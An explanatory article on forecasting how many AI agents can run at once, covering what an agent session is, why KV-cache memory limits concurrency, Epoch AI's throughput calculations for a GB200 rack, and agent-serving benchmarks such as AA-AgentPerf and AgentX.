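# Forecasting how many AI agents can run at once, and how to check the forecasts

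## What is being counted in a forecast of agent numbers

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop: the model reasons about a goal, uses a tool such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and continues. Software developers use agents to write and test code, and other businesses use them for research, sales and office work. Because a data centre can run many copies of the same model, forecasters have begun to estimate how many agents could work at once. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Economic impact of AI* (2026) that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running the strongest models.

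The meaning of a forecast of agent numbers depends on what the forecaster counted. "A million agents" can mean that the hardware has room for a million separate sessions, that a million agents are cooperating on one task, or that the agents' output matches the work of a million people. Because of how agents run, a system can score very high on one of these measures and low on the others.

### One agent at work

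People have used the word "agent" loosely. The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter and had a language model sort them into 13 groups. He settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where an LLM is a large language model. Willison (2025) heard a nearly identical definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic at one of the company's conferences. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition for its survey of products. A system had to do most of a task on its own, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer rather than only talk, and adapt to new tasks. Thirty products met these criteria and further tests of importance and availability. The simpler definition is enough for counting, with each session of a model running in such a loop counted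 as one agent.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The program around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the user's computer and the request, then sends it to the model. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, as opposed to training, which produces the model. The model receives the prompt as tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word.

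The model writes some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The surrounding program runs the command, and the model does no work for this session until the result comes back. The program then adds the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The model can then request another file, write the diagram or run a test, and each of these adds more text. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool request. If the user then complains that something is missing from the diagram, the program adds the complaint to the end of the same prompt and the loop starts again.

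The context, which is the text given to the model, mostly grows during a session. *CODA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the median session with more than one step, the context at its longest was 4.45 times its initial length. In a tenth of sessions, it was about 14 times or more. The context window is the most text a model can handle in one call. Near that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which is called compaction.

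### Why memory matters so much

A model handles each step in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the new input at once and computes intermediate results for every token. In decode, it writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The server saves the intermediate results in a KV (key-value) cache, so each time the agent runs a command, the model has to process only the newly added text instead of the entire session.

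Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, logged 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code in their daily work. At the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens from the cache (roughly the length of a novel), took in 875 new ones and wrote 214 (roughly a paragraph).

The chip can use the cache at full speed only when the cache is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory mounted beside the chip. HBM is scarce and must also hold the model. When many agents with long contexts run at once, their caches may not all fit. The server must then move some caches to slower storage or discard them and recompute them later, as *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) describes.

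The number of agents a machine "holds" therefore depends on how long each of them may wait. Jiang and colleagues replayed the TraceLab sessions on a simulated system of four older Nvidia chips. At the end of the run, the HBM held the caches of 21 sessions, at around 6 gigabytes each, while the ordinary memory held 57 and the solid-state drives held 316. These counts partly overlap because the slower stores keep copies of what is in the faster ones. Before the model could write, a session typically needed 0.3 seconds of preparation if its cache was already in HBM, 1.8 seconds if it was on the drives, and 8.8 seconds if it had been discarded. One could count 21 agents on this system or more than 300. A capacity figure therefore needs a service level, meaning the minimum output speed and maximum waiting time allowed for each agent.

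Waiting also lets a chip serve more agents than it could generate text for at once. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) reports that listing a directory took 49 milliseconds, while the slowest tool call among its examples took 83 seconds. In the TraceLab sessions, tools took up about 60% of the time between a user's request and the final answer. Most calls finished quickly, but the 4% that ran longer than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. During a long call, the chip can generate text for another agent. But the idle session's cache still takes up memory, and clearing it too early means the server has to rebuild it when the tool returns.

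### Sessions, teams and human-equivalent work

Capacity is the number of concurrent agents, meaning sessions open and being served at the same moment, including those briefly waiting for a tool. Engineers can measure it directly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* describes a test that replays the timing and length of recorded coding sessions on different machines and counts the live agents each machine sustains. This count can differ from the number of requests because an agent can start subagents, which are helpers with their own contexts. Since 44% of the recorded sessions include subagents, fifty live agents may have more than fifty requests at the chip at once. The replay uses synthetic text in place of the original code, so it can't show whether any agent did its job correctly.

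Team size is the number of agents working on one shared task. Often a coordinator, which is itself an agent or a program, splits up the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. If a million customers each run one agent separately, there are a million sessions but no team. Every documented team is far smaller than the tens of millions of sessions in the capacity forecasts.

Human-equivalent work is the hardest of the three to count, because someone has to choose an exchange rate between machine output and human effort. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from 2025, starts with thinking speed. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing a system's daily tokens by 240,000 gives a number of "digital workers". But a token from a model may not be worth as much as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI added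 a second rate, based on a study by the evaluation group METR. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's model GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full working day. The highest rate, 8 million tokens a day, is 33 times the lowest, 240,000. This spread helps explain why Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, 7 million digital workers, has a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

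The three quantities can differ widely for the same company, and a press release could truthfully cite any of them. In a hypothetical example, a company's chips can keep 1,000 sessions open at a speed its users accept. One afternoon, 960 sessions serve separate users with separate tasks, while the other 40 work together to rewrite one large program. Each session produces a million tokens a day on average. The company's capacity is 1,000 agents, and its largest team is 40. It has about 4,200 digital workers at the thinking-speed rate, or between 125 and 1,250 at the rate taken from software tasks.

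None of them measures useful work. Suppose the 40 agents write three versions of the same component and the company keeps one. The discarded versions contribute nothing to the finished program, but the tokens used to write them still count in full towards the number of digital workers. The conversion also applies only to tasks the models can do, as Epoch AI stressed, and that limit still matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met its standard for an employee.

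### Other ways the count can change

Some published totals count registrations. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reports that the company could see more than 500,000 agents internally in March 2026, but that they produced only about 65,000 responses a day for employees. Even if each response came from a different agent, roughly seven in eight agents gave employees no response on a typical day. The total for Moltbook, a social network advertised as a site for AI agents, is even less reliable. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the security company found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners in the site's exposed database. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

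The number of agents running at once also depends on how long each one runs. Half of the TraceLab sessions ended within 5.1 minutes, while the median was 36 minutes in a smaller group that Tiwari and colleagues observed, made up of members of their own laboratory. A few TraceLab sessions stayed open for more than a week, mostly because the user had gone away. Waiting for a human made up 92% of all TraceLab session time. For a rough calculation, suppose that users start a million sessions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and that each is open for 8.2 hours, with 16 minutes of writing by the model and 23.5 minutes of tool use, which are the TraceLab averages.

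| What one counts | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Sessions started in a day | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions open at a given moment | about 342,000 |
| Sessions with the model writing or a tool running | about 27,500 |
| Sessions with the model writing | about 11,200 |

The third row comes closest to a count of concurrent agents, and it is less than 3% of the first. Real use isn't spread evenly over time. If most users work the same office hours, the peak will be well above the average, and the operator needs enough chips for the peak. An annual average and a peak figure for the same service can therefore differ widely even when both are accurate.

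Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session. Each day, one such agent runs for as long as 288 consecutive five-minute sessions. It runs 168 hours a week, so they equate it with about four full-time employees. They state that this compares only hours, and that the quality of the work varies.

The choice of model can change the total more than any other factor. Forecasters usually mean "frontier" models, the most capable ones available, but Li and Bye's estimate rises to about 1.9 billion agents if the efficient model DeepSeek V4 Pro is used instead. This total counts every agent equally, although an efficient model may fail at tasks that a frontier model would finish.

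### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about agent numbers support different conclusions. A calculation from chips, memory and power can show how many sessions would fit if its assumptions about the model and context length hold. A hardware measurement can show how many sessions a particular machine serves at a stated speed. Theory can show what would stop a large team from getting proportionally more done, and under which conditions. In a controlled experiment, researchers vary the number of agents and hold other things fixed, so they can attribute a change in results to team size. A case report can show that a team of a given size finished a job, but rarely whether a smaller team could have. A public forecast shows what its author expected, and it becomes a test of the author's method once someone has compared it with the outcome.

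## Calculating how many agents one machine can serve

A forecaster has to choose a model, a machine and a typical request before calculating what one machine can serve. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 connected AI chips. In the main example, each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. That is much shorter than most agent sessions, but the same formulas apply to longer requests.

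### How long each stage takes

An AI chip does arithmetic, and it moves data between its high-bandwidth memory and its processing units. It can do both at once, so Epoch AI takes the time for a stage to be the longer of the two:

time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

NVIDIA lists 13.4 terabytes of HBM for the rack, with a combined speed of 576 terabytes a second. The rack can do 720 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI assumes for the model's weights (the values it learned in training). Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, uses eight-bit numbers. Epoch AI's table omits the rack's speed on eight-bit numbers, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives 5 quadrillion operations a second per chip, or 360 quadrillion for the rack.

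Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Each costs one multiplication and one addition:

weight operations per token = 2 × active weights

That makes 64 billion operations. Attention adds more:

attention operations per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

Here d_k and d_v are the lengths of the "key" and the "value", two lists of 128 numbers each that the model computes for a token and uses when processing later tokens. The model repeats the comparison in 64 parallel "heads" in each of 61 layers, according to NVIDIA. A token halfway through an 8,000-token prompt has 4,000 tokens before it, so attention takes about 8 billion operations. Halfway through a 128,000-token prompt, attention takes 128 billion operations per token, twice as many as the weights require.

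In prefill, these operations take about 0.9 milliseconds per user for the whole 8,000-token prompt, which Epoch AI rounds to 1. Computing for B users therefore takes about B milliseconds. The chips read the 500 gigabytes of weights once for all users, in 0.87 milliseconds, and write each user's KV cache in about half a microsecond. For any sizeable group of users, moving the data takes much less time than computing, so computing time determines how long prefill takes.

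Decode works the other way round. The model writes one token per user at each step, and the chips have to read all the weights again for every step. Over 1,000 steps, this takes 868 milliseconds. They must also read each user's cache at each step:

cache bytes = numbers per token per layer × layers × bytes per number × context length

For Kimi K2.6, this comes to about 35,000 bytes per token, or 300 megabytes for a user halfway through the reply. Reading those 300 megabytes 1,000 times, once per token, takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user, while the arithmetic for those 1,000 tokens takes 0.3 milliseconds.

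Reading the weights takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are, because each read serves everybody. The rack takes 868 milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user, and about 918 milliseconds to write 100,000 tokens for 100 users. Serving many users together is called batching, and without it a large model would be far too expensive to run.

### Where throughput stops growing

During decode, much of the rack's arithmetic capacity is idle, and during prefill, much of its memory bandwidth is. Chunked prefill uses both. The server cuts new prompts into pieces and processes them alongside the decode steps of other users. The time for a full cycle, in which B users each get a prompt read and 1,000 tokens written, is then the larger of total computing time and total data-moving time. Epoch AI's rounded version is:

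cycle time = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

For small B, the second term is larger, and each extra user adds a lot of output for little extra time. With 100 users, the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. The terms are equal at 869 users, where output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Output is the same with 2,000 users, because computing time is now the larger term and grows in proportion to the number of users.

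The rack can serve many more users than the 869 at the crossover. At that point, each user receives about 770 tokens a second, and Epoch AI takes 35 as the minimum acceptable speed. On the same formula, the rack could serve about 19,000 users at 35 tokens a second. Its total output would be the same as at the crossover, but divided among more users.

Epoch AI's figures don't all agree. The formula allows 0.5 milliseconds per user for the arithmetic of decode, but the article earlier gives 0.3, which it describes as the time for each step even though that figure covers all 1,000 steps. Using 0.3 moves the crossover from 869 to about 1,090 users, and removing all rounding moves it to about 1,340. The crossover is this sensitive because it equals 869 milliseconds divided by the small difference between the two growth rates. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 users,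 while the simple formulas give between 180 and 285, depending on whether the computation for each prompt token covers the full prompt or only the half that precedes it on average. According to a footnote, Epoch AI's published results use a fuller version of the model in which attention cannot overlap as neatly as the rest of the work, which may explain part of the gap. In every version, the crossover falls by a factor of about five to seven between 8,000 and 25,000 tokens, because longer prompts add computing time faster than data-moving time.

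vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used open-source serving program, found that even with chunking, one long prompt could take up every step's token allowance while agents with only a few new tokens waited behind it. The team capped each prompt at 512 tokens per step. On one model, this raised the number of tokens processed by up to 93%, but the long prompts took longer to start producing output.

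Speculative decoding speeds up the decode stage. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. If three tokens pass, the chips have read the weights and caches once instead of three times. Epoch AI estimates the gain at about threefold for decode and 1.6 to 2 times for the whole request, since prefill doesn't benefit. But checking drafts takes arithmetic, so the method stops helping once computing is the bottleneck. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its model of that name, describes a version that drafts five tokens at a time and varies how many the main model checks depending on how busy the system is.

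### Fitting the model to real machines

No real system reaches these speeds, so Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 recorded runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6, and fitted three corrections. Chips achieved about 65% of their stated computing speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, and each decode step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. The 30% looks low partly because it also includes the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the theory omits.

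The corrections matter most with few users. In theory, a single user on the rack would get about 1,150 tokens a second, with each step taking 0.87 milliseconds. After the corrections, each step takes about 8 milliseconds, so the user gets about 130 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Across the 111 runs, the uncorrected theory was too optimistic by a factor of five on average.

At full load the loss is smaller. The rack's output falls from 640,000 tokens a second (610,000 elsewhere in the article) to 400,000, roughly what the 65% computing efficiency alone would produce. That is enough for about 11,400 users at 35 tokens a second each. This figure is an extrapolation because the largest Kimi runs in the data used far fewer than 72 chips.

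The corrections also move the crossover, so the figure of 870 users applies only to an ideal machine. Dividing the two terms of Epoch AI's formula by 0.65 and 0.30 raises the crossover to about 4,500 users, even before adding the fixed delay. If speculative decoding then cuts the number of decode steps to a third, the crossover falls to about 550.

### The separate limit of memory capacity

The calculation so far assumes that every user's cache fits in HBM. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, point out that a machine can run out of memory while its computing power and bandwidth are underused, and that models based only on those two miss this limit. They propose measuring the memory needed per request, which they call the capacity footprint. It is the request's own cache plus its share of the weights, and only the share of the weights shrinks as more users join.

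Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves 12.9 terabytes of the rack's HBM for sessions. At 35,000 bytes per token, a session of 9,000 tokens takes 315 megabytes, so about 41,000 fit. A session of 129,000 tokens takes 4.5 gigabytes, so about 2,900 fit.

Whether memory is the first limit depends on how much of each prompt is new. For recorded coding sessions, vLLM reports that more than 96% of the input was already in the cache. The table applies the unrounded formulas to an ideal rack that generates 35 tokens a second for each session and 1,000 tokens per request.

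| Request | Limit from computing | Limit from moving data | Limit from memory space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, all new | 24,500 | 53,400 | 41,000 |
| 128,000 tokens in, all new | 480 | 3,500 | 2,900 |
| 128,000 tokens in, 96% reused | 4,100 | 3,500 | 2,900 |

Computing is the tightest limit in the first two rows. In the third row, reuse removes most of the prefill, so the computing limit rises more than eightfold and memory space becomes the tightest limit. Memory space is also the tightest limit for long agent sessions, because each turn makes the cache bigger but adds little new text to process.

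On a real machine, at Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies, data movement would limit the third row to about 800 sessions. Speculative decoding raises that limit to about 3,000, and computing becomes the tighter limit, at no more than 2,700. Both limits apply only to sessions in which the model is working, but sessions waiting for a tool also take up memory. If agents spend 60% of their time waiting for tools, as in the TraceLab sessions, 2,700 working sessions correspond to about 6,700 open ones. The rack has memory for only 2,900, so memory becomes the first limit. Without speculative decoding, data movement would still be the first limit, at 2,000 open sessions.

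Measurements show servers reaching the memory limit. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two generations of Nvidia chips running the same model on replayed coding sessions. The newer B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, but its caches held almost twice as many tokens (about 43 million against 22 million), presumably because the model's weights take up the same space on both. The B300 system found 91% of the text it needed in HBM with 384 sessions, while the B200 system found 73% with 196. Both systems had cache space for about 112,000 tokens per session.

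A badly managed server can stop altogether when memory runs out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a fault in LMCache, a program that stores and reloads caches. Each request reserved space for its whole cache before loading any of it, until the memory was full of requests that were all waiting for more space. One test with 32 simultaneous sessions froze after 28 requests. After developers changed the program to reserve space piece by piece, the test completed 120 requests.

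### Smaller, shared and relocated caches

The most direct remedy is a smaller cache. Kimi K2.6 already uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed list of about 575 numbers per token in each layer, instead of the 16,384 that full keys and values for 64 heads would take. Attention in decode then needs roughly four times the arithmetic, but this is usually worthwhile because the machine has spare arithmetic capacity during decode.

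DeepSeek has compressed further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and about 2% of that of a common older design. V4.1-Flash needs only 890 bytes per token in HBM, about a fortieth of the Kimi figure. Its design shows where the saving comes from:

- The 38 layers that look back over the whole context share four sets of stored entries between them, instead of keeping one each.
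- Three of the four sets merge every two tokens into one entry, which makes 2.5 entries per token in total.
- Each entry uses four-bit numbers and takes about 356 bytes, including a short key for finding it. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 890.

At this size, a 129,000-token session takes 115 megabytes, so the 12.9 terabytes in the Kimi example would hold more than 110,000 sessions. The model also keeps a small cache of recent tokens, which the 890 bytes exclude. Other limits would cap the number of sessions well below 110,000. Those limits also loosen, but by less, because the model looks up a fixed number of entries instead of reading the whole cache. Extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per written token by only a quarter.

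Bigger models don't necessarily have bigger caches. Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, has 2.8 trillion weights, but only 24 of its 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the context. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that K3's cache takes 22.9 gibibytes per million tokens when stored as 16-bit numbers, about a third of what K2.6 would need in the same format.

Sessions can also share part of a cache. Many agents start from the same instructions and tool descriptions, and some subagents start from a copy of their parent's context. The server needs to store this common beginning only once. If all the 129,000-token Kimi sessions shared their first 20,000 tokens, the rack could hold about 3,400 of them instead of 2,900. The memory savings are modest, and the larger benefit of reuse is still avoiding repeated prefill.

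The third remedy is to move idle caches to cheaper memory. Quilici and colleagues cite a test in which reloading a 32,000-token cache from a server's ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, against 2.5 seconds to recompute it. NVIDIA lists 17 terabytes of ordinary memory in the GB200 rack. Servers typically copy every cache to ordinary memory as soon as they create it, so much of that space holds duplicates of what is in HBM. SemiAnalysis therefore recommends 1.5 to 3 times as much ordinary memory as HBM cache space, and the rack has only about 1.3 times. The rack could hold roughly 3,800 different long sessions, about 900 more than with HBM alone.

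Moving caches also takes time, which adds up when the server does it constantly. SemiAnalysis found that the older H200 chips, which have less HBM, relied so heavily on ordinary memory at high loads that waiting times became unreasonable. Solid-state drives are even slower but suit sessions whose user is away. DeepSeek keeps the main part of each cache on such drives for at least 72 hours, so a user can return the next day without the model having to reprocess everything.

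### What the calculation leaves out

Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, but SemiAnalysis warns that such fixed requests don't reproduce a long agent session. In the recordings of Quilici and colleagues, the median input was 142,000 tokens and the median output was 444. The median gap between turns was 3.84 seconds, mostly for tool use, and about a tenth of the gaps lasted more than a minute. The number of agents a rack supports therefore depends on how well the server chooses which idle caches to move out of HBM.

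The memory figures also assume that the rack stores each cache once. According to vLLM, a common way of splitting a model across chips puts a full copy of this type of cache on every chip in the group. With groups of eight, the rack would hold a few hundred long Kimi sessions instead of 2,900. Engineers can avoid the copies, but the alternatives require more communication between chips.

The largest unknown is the design of closed models. Epoch AI guesses from prices that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini. Quilici and colleagues place Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models and use it as a stand-in for them. Even if these guesses about size are correct, the number of bytes each model caches per token is still unknown, and it differs by a factor of about 40 between Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone.

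## Measuring how many agents real hardware serves

Testers can avoid many of these uncertainties by running a model on a real machine and adding agents until the service becomes too slow. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, released one such test, AA-AgentPerf, in June 2026, and SemiAnalysis released another, AgentX, that August. Both replay recorded coding sessions, but one test's "agent" puts a much heavier load on the machine than the other's.

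### How AA-AgentPerf finds a maximum

Artificial Analysis made the recordings by having three open models fix issues in public code repositories. According to its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), sessions run for up to 200 turns and their contexts can grow past 100,000 tokens, although the average input is about 27,000. The test set is private so that vendors can't tune their systems to it.

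Each simulated agent works through recorded sessions one after another, with no break between them. At each tool call, the test pauses for a time drawn from real tool durations instead of executing the call. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives a range of under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds for these pauses, with a median of about 1 second.

At launch, a system running DeepSeek V4 Pro had to meet one of three service levels:

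| Minimum output speed for each agent | Maximum wait for the first token |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 10 seconds |
| 60 tokens a second | 5 seconds |
| 180 tokens a second | 3 seconds |

Three quarters of requests had to reach the minimum speed, and 95% had to start within the maximum wait. To find the largest number of agents a system could serve, the test doubled the number until the system missed a target, then ran a binary search between the last success and the first failure. For example, if 8 agents passed and 16 failed, it would try 12 next, then 10 if 12 failed, then 11 if 10 passed. A binary search takes only a few more steps even when the range covers thousands of agents. The test counted only periods in which all the agents had been active for at least 30 seconds.

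Vendors could use the methods that companies use in production, including cache reuse, speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode. Artificial Analysis also checked accuracy, so a vendor couldn't gain capacity by making the model's answers worse.

### The launch figures

NVIDIA published these results for its GB300 rack and its older H200 chips:

| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 | Ratio |
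|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |

At 57.5 agents per chip, a full rack of 72 GB300 chips serves about 4,140 agents. The GB300's advantage over the H200 is larger per chip than per megawatt because a GB300 chip uses more power. Dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt gives about 940 watts per GB300 chip under load and 540 watts per H200.

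The service level behind the figures is less clear. NVIDIA's post labels them with a minimum of 30 tokens a second, which is not one of the three levels Artificial Analysis published. The post lists levels of 30, 100 and 300, while NVIDIA's shorter announcement of the results uses 20 and 60. The news outlet Forkast reports a higher figure for the GB300, 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second.

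The two GB300 figures are consistent if NVIDIA's 61,400 agents per megawatt assumes a minimum speed of 30 tokens a second and Forkast's 91,507 assumes 20. Multiplying agents by minimum speed then gives 1.84 million tokens a second per megawatt for NVIDIA and 1.83 million for Forkast. We would expect similar totals because a fully loaded system's total output stays roughly constant. The 61,400 figure therefore most likely applies to a minimum of 30 tokens a second, perhaps from an earlier draft of the service levels. The better figure for the published minimum of 20 is 91,507.

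"Per megawatt" here means per megawatt of accelerator power. Artificial Analysis measured the power drawn by the AI chips and their high-bandwidth memory, excluding other processors, networking and cooling. If accelerators hypothetically used 60% of a data centre's electricity, 61,400 agents per megawatt of accelerator power would equal about 37,000 per megawatt for the whole site.

The 24-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 also depends on who tuned each system, so it can't be attributed to the chips alone. NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and AMD's MI355X. Artificial Analysis warned that those two systems might have more room for improvement for this reason. Tuning can matter as much as a new generation of chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system tripled the peak throughput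 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200 chips, compared with vLLM on the same chips. By doubleAI's own measurements on AgentX, the older B200 then beat every comparable published GB300 result.

### What the leaderboard measures now

In September 2026, the main measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* leaderboard was still concurrent agents per megawatt. It is now total throughput per megawatt, plotted against output speed, and the benchmark uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Testers run each system with several fixed numbers of agents, for at least ten minutes at each number, and plot the best combinations of throughput and speed.

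The new measure is harder to turn into a number of agents because throughput includes every input token, even those the server takes from its cache. Requests have a median output of about 150 tokens and an average input of about 27,000, so nearly all of the throughput is input, and most of that is text the model has already processed. A reader who mistook throughput for the number of tokens written would overestimate the work done by a factor of 50 or more.

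Newer hardware results come from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to NVIDIA's GB300 rack:

| Concurrent requests | Total output (tokens a second) | Output per request (tokens a second) | Wait for the first token, exceeded by one request in ten |
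|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

These are requests rather than agents, so they aren't directly comparable to the 4,140 agents on the GB300 rack. But they show how much the service level matters, since the platform served 300 times as many requests at about a fifth of the speed.

### AgentX and its heavier sessions

AgentX uses recordings of SemiAnalysis staff working with Claude Code. SemiAnalysis logged the sessions with the staff's consent and selected 393 that had at least 20 requests and no more than 10 subagents at once.

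SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* explains that the company removed the code and prompts by replacing each block of 64 tokens with an identifier that depends on the blocks before it. Two requests that began with the same text still begin with the same identifiers. The replay program fills the blocks with synthetic text, and the server can reuse its cache as it could with the original. Each replay starts between a quarter and three quarters of the way through a session, and the server fills its caches before the hour-long measurement begins, so it has to handle long contexts from the start.

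Synthetic text is a problem for speculative decoding because a small model may predict it more or less easily than real code. SemiAnalysis therefore separately measures how many of the small model's predictions the main model accepts, and sets the replay to use that number.

| | AA-AgentPerf at launch | AgentX |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Most agents served at a fixed service level | Throughput, speed and waiting time at many agent counts |
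| Recorded sessions | Open models fixing public code | Staff using Claude Code |
| Typical input | 27,000 tokens (mean) | 142,000 tokens (median) |
| Pauses between turns | About 1 second (median), 5 at most | 3.8 seconds (median), with a tenth over a minute |
| Requests from one agent | One at a time | Several at once if it has subagents |

AgentX lets the reader choose the service level, and that choice can determine whether a system passes. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to SGLang, an open-source serving program, that made the server write some output between long prompts. Throughput rose by 141% and the longest gaps between tokens shrank by 97%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Under AA-AgentPerf's rules, the system would have failed both before and after the change, because even the most lenient level allows only ten seconds for the first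 token.

Ratios between machines also depend on the chosen speed. For Alibaba's model Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia systems performed over 20 times better than AMD's at 90 tokens a second per user. For Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 rack on performance per dollar at some speeds. The same caution applies to Nvidia's own measurement, reported in Koparkar (2026), *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on coding sessions. An older machine serves very few agents at a speed it can barely reach, so almost any newer machine will look many times better at that speed.

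### Epoch AI's index of chips

Epoch AI released its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to compare chips. Forecasters have often added up different chips by their arithmetic speed, which misses much of what limits a server full of agents. According to *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), the index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It expresses performance in GB300 equivalents, so four chips that each score 0.25 would count as one GB300.

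A score for each type of chip is useful because a forecaster can multiply it by the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists one such calculation, in which agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. AA-AgentPerf and AgentX can't supply such scores directly, because they test particular systems with particular software.

But the index doesn't count agents. To convert it into a number of agents, a forecaster needs a measured number of agents per GB300 for a given model and service level. By NVIDIA's launch figure, chips equal to 1,000 GB300s would serve 57,500 agents. That would hold only if all the agents ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on sessions like those in AA-AgentPerf, and if the index ranked the chips correctly for that workload. With AgentX's longer sessions, the number would probably be much lower.

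### Why a measured count can exceed a simple calculation

The GB300 rack's 4,140 agents may look too high compared with the simple calculation. That calculation uses the previous section's ideal GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, with a typical AA-AgentPerf request of 27,000 tokens in and 150 out. If the model has to process the whole input each time and write 35 tokens a second, the rack has enough compute for only about 950 sessions. The following table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

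| Assumption | Sessions the computing limit allows |
|---|---|
| All input new, 35 tokens a second | 950 |
| Minimum speed lowered to 30 tokens a second | 1,100 |
| 96% of input already in the cache | 14,000 |
| One-second pause for a tool after each reply | 16,800 |

Cache reuse has by far the largest effect on how many agents the hardware can serve, so forecasts that treat agents' whole prompts as new text can be too low by a factor of ten.

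If nothing else differed, Epoch AI's minimum speed of 35 tokens a second would give a little over half as many agents as AA-AgentPerf's lowest level, 20 tokens a second.

Pauses for tool calls matter more when agents generate text quickly. At 30 tokens a second, a 150-token reply takes five seconds, so a one-second pause after each reply lets the machine serve a fifth more agents. At 180 tokens a second, the same reply takes 0.8 seconds, and the same pause lets the machine serve more than twice as many agents.

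With 96% of the input reused, memory space is again the tighter limit, and it allows about 13,600 Kimi sessions of this length. A model with a more compressed cache, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, could fit more sessions in the same memory.

The measured 4,140 is nearly four times the estimate without reuse and less than a third of the estimate with it. The comparison is rough because the GB300 is a newer chip and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. Still, a result between the two estimates is plausible, because the computing limit leaves out losses on real chips and the time to read thousands of caches at every step.

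### Processors and isolated environments

Both benchmarks leave out the commands that agents run on ordinary processors. If the 4,140 agents on a GB300 rack each write for five seconds and then use a tool for one, about 690 tools are running at any moment. If tools took 60% of the time, as they did for the real developers in the TraceLab sessions, about 2,500 would be running.

NVIDIA's specifications list 2,592 processor cores for the GB200 rack. If each tool kept one core busy, the real developers' pattern would take up almost all of them, and the cores also have to run the serving software. The true requirement could be lower, because a tool that waits for a website needs almost no processing, or higher, because one that compiles a large program can use dozens of cores.

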